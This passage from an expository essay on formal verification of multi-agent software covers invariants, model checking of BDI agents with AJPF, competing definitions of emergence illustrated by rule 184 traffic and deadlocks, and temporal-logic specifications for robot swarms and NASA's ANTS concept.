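The obvious candidate for an invariant is the property itself, "at most one agent has the resource". It is true, but the steps of the program do not preserve it by themselves. Suppose that one agent has the resource while *holder* is "nobody". At most one agent has the resource, as required, but the last block of the loop would now give it to a second agent. This situation never occurs, but the candidate doesn't rule it out. The proof needs a stronger invariant, which connects the imaginary list to the program's variable:

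*Any agent that has the resource is the current value of* holder.

This is true at the start, when no agent has the resource. Each part of the loop preserves it:

- A request changes only the queue.
- If the holder sends a release, no agent has the resource any longer, so *holder* can safely become "nobody". If any other agent sends a release, the invariant implies that this agent did not have the resource, and nothing changes.
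- The controller sends a grant only if *holder* was "nobody". By the invariant, no agent had the resource at that point, so the new holder is the only agent that has it.

Since a variable has only one value at a time, two agents never have the resource at once.

The argument about grants fails if a second copy of the controller runs with its own *holder*, because "nobody" in one copy no longer means that the resource is free. Hoare lists parallel execution among the subjects he does not cover, and reasoning about several programs at once requires additional methods.

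### Why requests get an answer

The liveness property "the controller eventually grants every request" is false for this program taken alone. If an agent never releases the resource, every agent in the queue waits forever. A verifier can still prove that if every agent that receives the resource eventually releases it, the controller eventually grants every request.

The proof is by counting the agents ahead in the queue. Suppose agent *x* joins the queue behind *n* others. If the resource is free, there are no others, because the controller never finishes a pass with the resource free and an agent waiting, so *x* gets it at once. Otherwise, each release removes the agent at the front of the queue, and newcomers join at the back. The number of agents ahead of *x* therefore falls by one with each release and never rises, so *x* receives the resource after *n* + 1 releases.

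If a stack replaces the queue, the number of agents ahead of *x* can rise, so this proof fails. The proof that two agents never have the resource at the same time still holds, because it does not depend on the order in which the controller serves the agents.

The controller's code specifies the order of service, but whether agents release the resource depends on their own programs. Someone who reads only the controller can therefore isolate the property that is conditional on agents releasing the resource, but not the unconditional one.

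### Invariants from observed runs

In both proofs, a person had to think of the right statement first. Software can help with this. Michael Ernst and colleagues developed a tool called Daikon in the late 1990s that proposes invariants after observing a program's runs:

1. Daikon adds instructions to the program that record the values of its variables at certain points, such as the start and end of each procedure.
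2. The engineer runs the program on a set of test inputs.
3. Daikon fills in a list of templates with the program's variables. Typical templates are "this variable is constant", "this variable is never larger than that one" and "these three variables satisfy a linear equation".
4. It discards every candidate that the recorded values contradict, filters out those that probably survived by chance, and reports the rest.

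Suppose a tester runs the division program on many values of *x* but always divides by 5. The recorded values fit the equations *x* = *r* + 5*q* and *y* = 5. The first is a special case of Hoare's invariant, *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*, and the second is only a fact about the tests. If the tester adds some divisions by 7, the new values contradict both equations. Hoare's invariant involves four variables, so a tool whose templates relate at most three variables cannot generate it.

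The controller gives a similar result. In tests with three agents that never ask for the resource while they have it, one agent has the resource and at most two wait, so a tool would report that the queue never contains more than two. If the tests also recorded which agents have the resource, the tool could report that any such agent is the holder. Both reports are true of every observed run, but only the second is true of the program, since a fourth agent would make the first false.

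A recovered invariant is therefore a conjecture. Further runs can refute it, but no finite number of runs can show that it always holds. Establishing it requires a proof that it is true at the start and that every step preserves it. A failed proof attempt does not show that the conjecture is false, since "at most one agent has the resource" is true, yet its proof needed a stronger invariant. A list of conjectures is still a useful start for understanding a large, undocumented program.

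### What a program knows

The properties discussed so far concern variables and messages, which an observer can record. Wooldridge and Ciancarini's requirement about valve 32 is harder to isolate, because it concerns what agents believe and intend, and nothing in a Pascal program marks a variable as a belief.

Researchers in distributed computing, among them Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, developed a definition of knowledge that works for any program. It belongs to a framework called interpreted systems. Each agent has a local state, which consists of everything in its memory at a given moment. A global state consists of the local states of all the agents together with the state of their surroundings. An agent cannot tell two global states apart if its own local state is the same in both. The definition of knowledge is then:

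Agent *i* knows φ in global state *s* if φ is true in every reachable global state in which *i* has the same local state as in *s*.

Suppose a Pascal program has a variable *open32*, which is true exactly when the program's sensor reports that valve 32 is open. If the sensor never fails and reports without delay, the valve is open in every reachable global state in which *open32* is true, so the program knows that the valve is open in those states. If the sensor can stick, some reachable state has the same program memory but a closed valve. The program then does not know that the valve is open, even when it is. The program's text is the same with either sensor, so a verifier has to examine the sensor too.

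This definition makes knowledge a precise property of conventional code, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of the valve. It doesn't cover beliefs, which can be false, because an agent can only know what is true in every state it cannot tell apart from the present one, and those include the present state itself. The definition also leaves intention undefined and implies that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including those its program could never compute.

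Logics of belief, desire and intention often rely on possible worlds. An agent believes φ if φ is true in every world compatible with its beliefs. In interpreted systems, the worlds are global states of a program. If a logic does not explain what its worlds are, nobody can tell from a running program whether a formula about its beliefs is true. In his 1992 doctoral thesis, Wooldridge built a simple model of multi-agent systems and used the histories of its runs to give meaning to logics of time and belief. In *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000), he held that a theory of agency can express properties of real multi-agent systems only if it is computationally grounded, meaning that someone can interpret it in terms of a concrete computational model.

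### Programs that store their beliefs

Another way to ground statements about belief is to write agents in a language that stores beliefs explicitly. These languages follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, desires or goals it would like to achieve, and intentions it is currently pursuing. The programmer supplies plans, each of which applies to a certain goal or event when the agent holds certain beliefs.

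*Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives a plan for an agent whose goal is to eat. If the agent believes it has money but no food, it adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten. The plan is a sequence of instructions, as in conventional code, but anyone can look up what the agent believes at each stage.

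Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe a tool for verifying such programs, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It extends Java PathFinder, a model checker for programs in Java, and works as follows:

1. An interpreter written in Java runs the agents and stores their beliefs, goals and intentions as data.
2. Java PathFinder runs the interpreter on a special virtual machine, which can return to any earlier choice and try the alternatives. In this way, it explores every possible run.
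3. AJPF translates the negation of the property into a small automaton, which it runs alongside the agents.
4. Each time an agent completes a reasoning cycle, in which it typically takes in new information, selects a plan and carries out a step, AJPF inspects the stored data and updates the automaton. If some run satisfies the negated property, the property is false and that run is a counterexample.

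The property language extends temporal logic with operators for agents. B(*a*, *f*) means that *f* follows from the beliefs that agent *a* has stored, by the rules of inference of its programming language. G(*a*, *f*) means that *f* is among the agent's goals. I(*a*, *f*) means that *f* is a goal for which the agent has already selected a plan. Each of these is either true or false in every state of the program, as Wooldridge requires. However, a "belief" here is whatever the program has stored under that name. The agent in the shopping example records that it has eaten because its plan contains an instruction to record it.

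AJPF can express only part of the requirement about valve 32. The requirement places one agent's belief inside another agent's intention, and Dennis and colleagues exclude such nested formulas. An engineer could write this instead:

□(B(*a*, open32) → ◇B(*b*, open32))

This means that whenever *a* believes the valve is open, *b* will eventually believe it too. The formula omits the intention, so a system in which *b* always found out from its own sensor would also satisfy it.

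AJPF saves time by treating parts of the agents' work as single steps. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues measured the effect in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, using an agent that picks up a block. Plain Java PathFinder visited 11,080 states and took about seven minutes to verify that the agent eventually picks up the block, whereas AJPF visited 11 states and took four seconds. Engineers using AJPF therefore have to avoid properties that depend on what happens in the middle of a reasoning cycle.

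### Satellites in formation

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) used AJPF on programs for small satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. The programs had not been designed for verification. A leader agent assigns positions to four satellites, and each satellite moves to its position and reports back.

One of the properties, which resembles the controller's exclusion rule, is that the leader never believes it has assigned two satellites to the same position. The example formula that Dennis and colleagues give compares the first satellite with the other three for the left-hand position in a line. The leader has no sensors and receives only messages, so they worked out from the satellites' programs which messages could arrive. AJPF then explored the possible combinations of these messages and verified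 the property, examining 1,563 states in 10 minutes and 53 seconds.

A leader that never assigned any positions would pass this check too. Dennis and colleagues also verified the liveness property that, if every satellite reports back after receiving its position, the leader eventually believes that the satellites are in formation. This verification explored 1,381 states and took just over 18 minutes.

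Both results concern the leader's beliefs, and a satellite may have drifted from where the leader believes it is. To draw conclusions about the satellites' real positions, an engineer has to establish separately that the sensors and control systems work. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this division by arguing that nobody can model the real world exactly. They argue that the most crucial task is to verify that an agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes is unsafe, and compare this with how people judge a competent person who makes the safest decision they can with the information available.

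The checks on a single satellite's program also revealed errors that simulation and testing had missed. For example, the program mishandled a report of a newly broken thruster that arrived after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre. The programmers added plans for such cases.

### What isolation costs

These examples refute the second premise for single programs, because they show that a property can be isolated even if it is written nowhere. Nobody had written the equation *x* = *r* + *y* × *q* into the division program, or the link between *holder* and possession into the controller, but both can be stated exactly and proved. Somebody still has to find and formulate the properties of code after it is written, whereas a designer who writes axioms has already stated some of the system's properties.

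People do much of the work of verification, because they have to think of the property and often of a stronger invariant as well. Hoare did not expect proofs of substantial programs to become widespread until much more powerful techniques were available, and he thought they would not be easy even then. But he also estimated that testing, the alternative, often took more than half the time spent on a programming project.

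Model checking replaces some of this effort with computing time. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues compared AJPF with earlier work on a program for two robots that collect and burn rubbish. The earlier work had translated the program into the input language of Spin, a fast general-purpose model checker. Spin verified a property of the robots in 65 seconds, examining 333,413 states. AJPF needed only 23,655 states for the same property but took nine hours, because each step of an agent involves many Java instructions. However, engineers using AJPF avoid the translation, which is tedious and easy to get wrong. With either tool, the number of states can grow exponentially as agents are added.

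A third drawback is that many results depend on assumptions about the program's surroundings. In another example from the satellite paper, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. Dennis and colleagues could prove that the robot eventually finds the person only by assuming that the person stays still and that the robot's sensors and motors work. They see it as an advantage that their method makes such assumptions explicit. If engineers assume less, the tool must check more inputs, including some that may be impossible. In a check of a car's cruise control, these included reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time.

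Accepting these drawbacks gives conventional code some of the modularity that made axioms attractive. Hoare points out that once a programmer has stated what a subroutine must achieve, any other subroutine that meets the same conditions can replace it.

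## What makes a property emergent

An engineer can isolate a property of a single program even if nobody has written it down, so if the second premise is true of groups of agents, emergence must add an obstacle of its own. Whether it does depends partly on what "emergence" means. Some definitions require that the observer be ignorant or that a proof be lacking, which makes the premise true by definition. The definitions are easier to test on an emergent property that a reader can understand completely.

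### Cars on a ring

Picture a circular road of *n* cells with *m* cars on it, at most one to a cell. All the cars act at the same time, and each runs the same program:

```
at every step:
    if the next cell was empty when the step began, move into it
    otherwise, stay
```

Mathematicians know this system as rule 184. It is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that all update together, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. In the following run, 1 stands for a car and 0 for an empty cell. The cars drive to the right and re-enter on the left. Three cars, *A*, *B* and *C*, start bumper to bumper on six cells:

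| Moment | Ring | Empty cells ahead of *A*, *B*, *C* | Blocked cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111000 | 0, 0, 3 | *A*, *B* |
| 2 | 110100 | 0, 1, 2 | *A* |
| 3 | 101010 | 1, 1, 1 | none |
| 4 | 010101 | 1, 1, 1 | none |

From moment 3 on, every car moves at every step. With four cars on the six cells, this never happens. The states 110110, 101101 and 011011 repeat forever, with two cars moving and two waiting at each step.

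Let *free* mean that every car has an empty cell in front of it. "Free flow is eventually permanent" is then the temporal formula ◇□*free*. Engineers write formulas of this kind for swarms of robots too. The formula is true of every run if *m* is at most *n*/2, and of no run otherwise.

Counting the empty cells is enough to prove the impossible case. A car that moves enters an empty cell, and two cars never enter the same one, because only the car directly behind a cell can drive into it. So the number of cars that move in a step is at most the number of empty cells, *n* − *m*. If all *m* cars move, then *m* ≤ *n* − *m*, so *m* ≤ *n*/2. Four cars on six cells leave two cells empty, so at most two cars can move per step.

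For the other half, suppose that *m* is at most *n*/2.

1. Free flow lasts once it has begun. If every car moves one cell, the distances between them stay the same, so every car can move again.
2. Blockages travel backwards. If the car ahead moves, it leaves a space, so a car can be blocked at the next moment only if the car ahead of it is blocked now. A blockage therefore passes to the car behind or disappears, and the number of blocked cars never grows.
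3. A gap of two or more empty cells absorbs a blockage. When the car in front of the gap is blocked, the car behind the gap moves up by one cell and still has room. As long as the car in front keeps moving, the gap stays the same.
4. If any car is blocked, such a gap exists. There are at least as many empty cells as cars, so if one car has no empty cell ahead of it, another has at least two.

Each blockage moves back one car per step, so within *m* steps one of the blockages reaches a wide gap and disappears. The same argument applies to the remaining blockages until no car is blocked. In the table, *C* is the car behind *A* because the road is a ring. *C*'s gap of three cells shrinks by one each time it absorbs a blockage.

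The proof also works with cars and empty cells swapped, because an empty cell moves backwards whenever a car drives into it. On a crowded ring, the number of cars that move in each step therefore settles at exactly *n* − *m*. For example, on a ring of 100 cells with 60 cars, 40 cars eventually move in each step.

The cars' program contains no reference to *n*, *m* or jams. Free flow is a property of the whole group that arises from the cars' interactions and is not written into any car's rule.

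Another example is the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally, although the cells themselves don't move.

The other is a deadlock, which *Grammar-Based Set-Theoretic Formalization of Emergence in Complex Systems* (Luong, 2014) treats as an emergent property. Two programs share two resources, each of which only one program can hold at a time. One program takes resource 1 and then resource 2, and the other takes them in the opposite order. If each takes its first resource before either takes its second, both wait forever.

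### Surprise

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed in 1999 that emergence involves two languages and a surprise. A designer builds the system in one language, and an observer describes its behaviour in another. The observer is surprised because the link between the programmed interactions and the observed behaviour is not obvious. On the ring, the design language includes "next cell" and "move", and the observation language includes "jam" and "free flow".

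Stepney, Polack and Turner, in *Engineering Emergence*, object that a scientific property cannot depend on an observer's ignorance. They point out that otherwise gliders would be emergent only the first time we see them, and not even then if someone had told us what to expect. Free flow on the ring would stop being emergent for anyone who had followed the proof. A deadlock would be emergent for a novice but not for a colleague who had spent years tracking down deadlocks.

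The test also means that a proof that makes the link obvious stops the property from counting as emergent, so nobody could have an emergent property that they had verified and understood. But the test does not make such properties hard to state, because it presupposes that the observer already has a language for describing the behaviour.

Stepney and colleagues keep the two languages but don't require surprise. The global language must have concepts that the local one lacks, typically concerning larger stretches of space or time. One of their examples is Mondex, a system of electronic purses. Each purse adds to or subtracts from its own balance when certain messages arrive. In the global language, money passes from one purse to another in a single indivisible transfer, which they call weakly emergent. Free flow, gliders and deadlocks also qualify, whoever observes them. For Stepney and colleagues,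 the engineer's task is to start from a specification in the global language and find a local design that brings it about, so they assume that an emergent property can be specified.

### Derivable only by simulation

The philosopher Mark Bedau offered a stricter definition in 1997. He called a property of the whole weakly emergent if it can be derived from the behaviour of the parts, but only by simulation (Szabo and Teo, 2015, *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems*). One of his examples is the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life. It grows and changes for 1,103 steps before settling inside a region of 51 by 109 cells, and the practical way to find this out is to run it.

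Free flow is not weakly emergent in this sense, because the proof makes simulation unnecessary. The proof also covers rings of every size, which no finite number of runs could do. The deadlock is not weakly emergent either, since it follows from one sentence about who holds what. The glider is a borderline case. Simulation shows that it moves, but the simulation takes only four steps, so it is itself a short proof.

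The word "only" makes the definition hard to apply. Before anyone had found the counting argument, people might have mistakenly thought free flow on the ring was weakly emergent. Shalizi (2025) argues more generally in *Emergent Properties* that we can know we are unable to predict a property with our present abilities, but not that nobody could.

Weakly emergent properties can still be verified. If a system is deterministic and receives no external input, a complete run proves what happens from that starting point. Three cars can be arranged on six cells in twenty ways, so twenty runs would establish that traffic on this ring always reaches free flow, even if the engineer didn't know why. Weak emergence does rule out a shortcut that avoids the runs. The engineer would need a new set for seven cells, unless a separate argument showed that a result for groups of a certain size holds for every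 larger group.

### The whole minus the parts

The definitions so far leave it to a person to notice the emergent property. In 2003, Kubík proposed a definition that a computer could apply without knowing what to look for, and Szabo and Teo developed it further. They model each agent as a grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols, and all the agents write on one shared grid. A "word" is a complete state of the grid. The method has three steps:

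1. Let all the agents interact, and collect every state that the system reaches. This set is *L*whole.
2. Let each agent run alone on the grid, and superimpose the results in every possible combination. This set is *L*sum.
3. Remove from *L*whole every state that also belongs to *L*sum. The remaining states are the emergent ones.

The method's answer for the ring depends on what a state records. If a state records only the cars' positions, nothing is emergent, because a car alone on the ring visits every cell and superimposing three such cars produces every possible arrangement. If a state also records whether each car moved in the last step, *L*sum contains no state in which a car has just stood still, because a lone car always moves. The states at moments 2 and 3 are then emergent, because each includes at least one such car. The states from moment 4 on are not emergent, because every car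 has just moved, as it would have alone.

This is a reasonable verdict on the states, but it leaves out the property that the proof established, which is that the limit for free flow is half the cells. That limit is a fact about all runs on all rings, and no single state shows it.

The glider qualifies as emergent on an unbounded grid if each cell counts as an agent. A lone cell dies if it is live and stays dead if it is not, so superimposing lone cells never produces a live cell where there was none. But every later stage of the glider has live cells in places that were dead at the start.

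As with the ring, whether the method detects the deadlock depends on how states are described. If a state records only how far each program has got, the method misses the deadlock. Each program, when it runs alone, also reaches a point where it holds only its first resource, and superimposing these two points gives the deadlocked state.

### Flocks of ducks and geese

Szabo and Teo tested the method on simulated birds, using a model that Craig Reynolds devised in 1987. Each bird avoids collisions, matches the speed and direction of nearby birds of its own kind, and stays close to them. Szabo and Teo used equal numbers of ducks, which fly up to two cells per step, and geese, which fly up to three. They ran each simulation from a random start until a state repeated. On a grid of 8 by 8 cells, they obtained these averages over ten runs:

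| Birds | States in *L*whole | States in *L*sum | Emergent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 767 | 6 |
| 6 | 18 | 70,118 | 12 |
| 8 | 13 | 509,103 | 9 |
| 10 | 26 | 13,314,066 | 23 |

The interacting birds pass through very few states, but the combinations of lone birds quickly become unmanageable. Ten birds took about an hour.

To handle larger flocks, Szabo and Teo replaced *L*sum with a measure of how far each state differed from the initial one, on a scale from 0 to 1. They left out the part of the difference that the birds would have produced by flying alone, and counted the state as emergent if the rest exceeded 0.1. With this method, they simulated 1,024 birds on a 128-by-128 grid in about nine hours and classed 4,060 of the run's 4,072 states as emergent.

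Labelling a state emergent tells an engineer little when the label applies to more than 99 per cent of the states. Szabo and Teo acknowledge that an expert has to define a particular emergent property, such as flocking, before it can be identified. In one example with ten birds, they counted a state as flocking if at least five birds of the same kind flew together, each with an immediate neighbour of its own kind. Eleven of the twelve states in that run were emergent, and ten of those met this condition. Szabo and Teo also note that the measure of interaction depends on which attributes of the birds the modeller includes.

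The criterion for flocking is a fairly simple specification. Szabo and Teo could check it on every state of a run, although the birds' program contains no reference to flocks. But their experiments do not show that the birds flock from every starting position, because each run covers only one.

Luong's thesis, written under the supervision of Teo and Szabo, applies the method to the deadlock. Each of the two programs has four stages, which makes sixteen combined states, and thirteen of these are reachable. Luong classes a reachable state as emergent if reaching it requires steps by both programs. Six states qualify, including the deadlock and the state in which both programs have finished normally.

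With twelve programs, 90,112 states are reachable and 90,075 are emergent. The other 37 are the initial state and the three later stages of each program running alone. Luong found 36,864 deadlocks among the emergent states in about 24 minutes by looking for non-final states that no program can leave.

Luong considers the method more general than model checking because a model checker needs a specification of the property and this method does not. Finding the 90,075 states required no specification, but identifying the deadlocks required a definition of deadlock, which a model checker would also have needed. Luong also reports that for eight programs the method took 3.3 seconds and a model checker took 375 seconds. The comparison is uneven because the model checker examined every statement of the programs, whereas Luong had already reduced them to the steps that affect the shared resources.

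### Novel, robust and still deducible

Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, argues that a property can be emergent even if it can be deduced from the parts, whereas many authors call a property emergent only if nobody can derive it from them. He defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that is novel and robust relative to some comparison class, often the system's components. Behaviour is novel, roughly, if one cannot define it in terms of the comparison class or if it has features that the class lacks. It is robust if it stays the same under various assumptions about the class. Butterfield defines reduction as deducing one theory from another with the help of definitions that connect their vocabularies.

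He admits that the two ideas are in tension. A valid deduction adds no content to its premises, so it is puzzling how anyone could deduce something novel. His answer is that in some physical theories, new behaviour appears when a quantity such as the number of particles goes to infinity, and a physicist can deduce the behaviour by taking that limit.

The ring offers a simpler solution. Free flow with a threshold at half the cells is novel compared with a single car, which is never blocked and has no threshold, and it is robust because it does not depend on where the cars start. Yet the proof deduces it from the cars' program and the definition of free flow, which is that every car has an empty cell ahead. This is possible because the deduction uses all the cars and their arrangement, while the comparison class contains only one car at a time.

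The glider is novel compared with a single cell, which cannot move, and it travels the same way wherever it starts on an empty grid. The deadlock is novel compared with one program running alone, which always finishes. It is also robust in one respect, because it can occur whatever the programs compute, as long as they take the resources in opposite orders.

Butterfield concedes that people applying his definition may disagree about which comparison class is appropriate and how much variation a behaviour must survive. He does not claim that his is the best meaning of the word, and he accepts Bedau's as another.

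A much stronger notion of emergence would better support the second premise. Under it, a property is emergent only if nobody could deduce it even from complete knowledge of the parts and their relations. Some philosophers add that the whole must act on its parts in a way the parts do not account for. Shalizi thinks this is the only sense that should trouble people who want to explain wholes by their parts, and asks whether anyone knows a good example. Software is unlikely to provide one. For example, a jam affects a car only by filling the cell in front of it, and the car's program already covers that case.

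### How much an observer has to see

Ryan (2007), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, defines emergence using the scope and resolution of a description. Scope is the set of components and moments the description covers, and resolution is the finest difference it can register. A macrostate has a wider scope than a microstate, a coarser resolution, or both. A property is emergent if it is present in the macrostate and absent from the microstate. People often describe emergence in terms of levels instead, with the parts on a lower level and the emergent property on a higher one. Ryan considers this circular because levels are usually told apart by their emergent properties. *Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition* (2024) adopts Ryan's definition to study swarms and cellular automata.

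Ryan distinguishes differences of resolution from differences of scope. If the two descriptions differ only in resolution, he calls the property weakly emergent and attributes its emergence to a limitation of the observer. An aerial photograph may show only that traffic is dense, but anyone with a full list of the cars' positions can calculate the density. Once the observer knows how to derive the coarse description from the fine one, the property no longer counts as emergent.

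If the descriptions differ only in scope, the property is a novel emergent property and does not depend on what the observer knows. Ryan's clearest example is a Möbius strip made of triangles. The complete strip has one side, but removing any triangle leaves a strip with two.

On the ring, two neighbouring cells are enough to show that a car is blocked, but whether free flow is possible depends on the whole ring. An observer who sees five of six cells and reads 10101 cannot tell whether the ring holds three cars, which will eventually flow freely, or four, which never will. The glider requires scope in time as well as space, because it takes four steps to regain its shape and an observer has to compare five successive moments to see one full cycle. For the deadlock, the observer must see both programs, because a single program waiting for a resource looks the same whether or not the other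 will ever release it.

A property of this kind can be specified exactly, since its scope is part of its definition. But Ryan also argues that formal systems have a fundamental limit, in that neither mathematical models nor simulations can reproduce the first appearance of an emergent property. Ryan reasons that scientists who want to predict such a property must extrapolate from properties they have observed, and adding or averaging these cannot produce anything new. They need a nonlinear extrapolation, but there are always several, and only an experiment can decide between them, by which time the property has already occurred.

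This argument fits natural science better than software, because a programmer can read the rules that a biologist would have to infer from observations. The proof covers a ring of a million cells with 400,000 cars even if no such ring has ever existed, so nobody needs to extrapolate to know what will happen on it. Ryan's argument is somewhat stronger when agents act in a physical environment whose rules nobody fully knows.

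### Whether the word explains anything

The variety of definitions has led some people to doubt that the word is worth keeping. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Futility of Emergence*, complains that the usual definition, behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark. Yudkowsky agrees that superconductivity is emergent, for example, but adds that non-superconductivity is too. On this definition, calling a market crash emergent tells us almost nothing about it.

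*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares "emergent" with "recursive". Knowing that the sorting algorithm quicksort is recursive isn't enough to write it, but it narrows the search. Similarly, the post argues, calling consciousness an emergent property of the brain implies that single neurons are not conscious, so a conscious neuron would refute the claim.

A commenter replied that this definition is still too wide. It makes a mass of more than one kilogram an emergent property of the brain, because no neuron weighs that much. Another quoted Yudkowsky's 2009 remark that people keep defending the word by giving it a useful meaning, a different one each time. *Is Emergence Magic?* (2025) complains instead that Yudkowsky attacked weak versions of the idea and ignored its leading proponents.

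Shalizi agrees that the weakest sense of "emergent" is undemanding, since it covers even the volume of a gas. Under his stricter definition, one set of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other set and is easier to predict, as measured by information theory. This would exclude most arbitrary combinations of parts. In the ring, for example, predicting where each car will be requires knowing the whole arrangement, but predicting how many cars will eventually move per step requires only *m* and *n*, since the number is the smaller of *m* and *n* − *m*.

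Yudkowsky is right that calling a property emergent does not explain it. Calling free flow emergent does not explain why the threshold is half the cells, but counting the empty cells does. The word can still be useful to an engineer as a warning that reading one agent's program will not reveal the property. That does not mean the property is hard to state or prove. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence* compares the word with "recursive", and programmers routinely verify recursive algorithms.

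### Where the second premise is true by definition

The second premise is that nobody can isolate a property that emerges from conventional code. If emergence requires surprise, or if it means what Ryan calls weak emergence, this is close to true by definition, because a property stops counting as emergent once somebody understands how it follows from the parts. The premise then describes what people currently know, which a good proof can change. Strong emergence, by definition, also rules out deducing the property from the parts, but it has no clear examples in software.

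Bedau's definition requires less, excluding only derivations shorter than a simulation. Verification then takes more computation, but a person can still state a weakly emergent property exactly and check it by running the system. This leaves open whether anyone can isolate the property.

The question is also open under four other definitions, because none of them mentions what anyone can state or prove. They define emergence as a difference between two languages, a difference between the whole and the combined parts, novel and robust behaviour, or a property that appears only at a wider scope. Free flow on the ring is emergent under all but the second, and it is a counterexample to the premise, since one formula states it and a short argument proves it for every number of cars. Under the second, delays are emergent instead, and it is just as easy to state that some car has just stood still.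 These cars are far simpler than the agents in Jennings's factory, which negotiate and may refuse a request, so the ring does not show that engineers can state and prove emergent properties there.

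## Writing an emergent property down

The formula ◇□*free* means that traffic on the ring eventually becomes permanently free-flowing, and somebody could have written it without knowing the proof. A property that is hard to verify may still be easy to state. Mobile robots are a better test of this than cars on a ring because they can drift apart and lose contact.

### Robots that keep in radio contact

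In *Using Temporal Logic to Specify Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Winfield, Sa and colleagues specified a swarm of robots that stays together by radio. The robots have no information about their own positions or each other's. Each one drives straight ahead and regularly broadcasts a message, which every robot within range answers. If the number of answers falls below a threshold α, the robot treats this as a sign that it is leaving the swarm and turns round. Once enough robots answer again, it turns in a random direction, so that the swarm doesn't collapse into a clump. A higher α makes the swarm smaller and denser.

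To keep the formulas short, Winfield and colleagues put the robots on a grid, let them move one at a time in the four compass directions, and left out collision avoidance. They also set α to 1, so a single neighbour is enough. Each robot is then in one of two motion states, "forward" or "coherence", and follows this rule:

| Motion state | Neighbour in range? | Action | Next motion state |
|---|---|---|---|
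| forward | yes | drive ahead | forward |
| forward | no | turn round and drive | coherence |
| coherence | no | drive ahead | coherence |
| coherence | yes | turn left or right at random and drive | forward |

The rule refers only to whether the robot itself has a neighbour. A formula for the whole swarm takes four steps:

1. Choose a fact about the group that an observer could measure. Here it is which robots are in radio contact.
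2. Define it from the states of single robots. If robot *i* is at (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) and the radio range is *r*, then inRange(*i*, *j*) means √((*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)² + (*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*)²) < *r*. Robot *i* is connected if inRange(*i*, *j*) is true for some other robot *j*.
3. Quantify over the agents. ∀*i* connected(*i*) means that no robot is alone at this moment.
4. Quantify over time. □◇∀*i* connected(*i*) means that, however long the swarm has been running, a moment when no robot is alone still lies ahead.

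The second step uses coordinates, which the robots don't have. This is allowed because the formula belongs to the designer's external language, and no robot has to evaluate it. In the fourth step, "always" without "eventually" would be too strict, because a robot turns round only after it has lost contact.

The order of the operators matters too. Suppose four robots form two pairs that take turns being in contact, over and over. Every robot is connected again and again, so ∀*i* □◇connected(*i*) is true. But all four are never connected at the same moment, so □◇∀*i* connected(*i*) is false. The English sentence "every robot is repeatedly in contact" could mean either.

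### What the formulas let through

Winfield and colleagues also give a stronger property: from some moment on, every robot has at least *k* others in range. They note that the swarm could still split into separate groups of *k* + 1 robots. They offer their formulas only as illustrations of the approach.

Under the simplified rule, the only runs that satisfy the stronger property end in convoys, which is also odd because the formula seems to describe a tight swarm. A robot turns only if it is alone or has just regained contact, so if no robot is ever alone again, each makes at most one more turn and then drives straight ahead for ever. As long as all the robots keep moving and the ground has no edge, only robots heading the same way stay in contact.

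A designer who wants the swarm to be in one piece can quantify over groups of robots as well as single ones:

□◇∀*A* (*A* is neither empty nor the whole swarm → some robot in *A* is in range of some robot outside *A*)

This means that, at any point in time, there is a later moment when, however an observer divides the swarm into two groups, some robot in one group is in contact with a robot in the other. Quantifying over groups goes beyond first-order logic, but if the number of robots is fixed, the designer can list every possible division instead. Ten robots can be divided into two groups in 511 ways.

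The description of the robots needs the same care. Winfield and colleagues' formulas let only one robot act at a time but don't require every robot to get a turn, so they permit a run in which a stray robot never acts and stays alone for ever. Adding the formula ∀*i* □◇acts(*i*) would exclude such runs.

All these faults concern what the formulas mean, and a designer can find and correct them without proving that the swarm stays together. Winfield and colleagues had only begun to experiment with a theorem prover, and researchers later used model checkers to examine the same rule.

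### Four languages for a thousand spacecraft

NASA's Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS) was a concept for exploring the asteroid belt with 1,000 spacecraft of about one kilogram each. About 80 per cent would be workers, each with a single instrument. Leaders would decide which asteroids were worth studying, and messengers would relay information. The planners expected to lose 60 to 70 per cent of the spacecraft. The swarm would have to make its own decisions because it would be too far away to be controlled from Earth.

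Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues, in *Experiences applying Formal Approaches in the Development of Swarm-Based Space Exploration Systems*, wrote partial specifications of an ANTS leader in four formalisms. Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) and the Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems (WSCCS) are process algebras, which describe systems as communicating processes. The other two are Unity Logic and X-machines (state machines with a memory).

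| Formalism | What it could express | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| CSP | Messages within and between spacecraft, including errors that depend on their timing | Any way to evaluate emergent behaviour |
| WSCCS | The priority and relative frequency of each action | A memory for goals, and effective tools for more than two agents |
| Unity Logic | Actions and states as logical statements, open to proof | Abstract ideas such as mission goals, and reasons for choosing an action |
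| X-machines | Changing goals and a changing model of the surroundings | A robust way to predict what one or more spacecraft will do |

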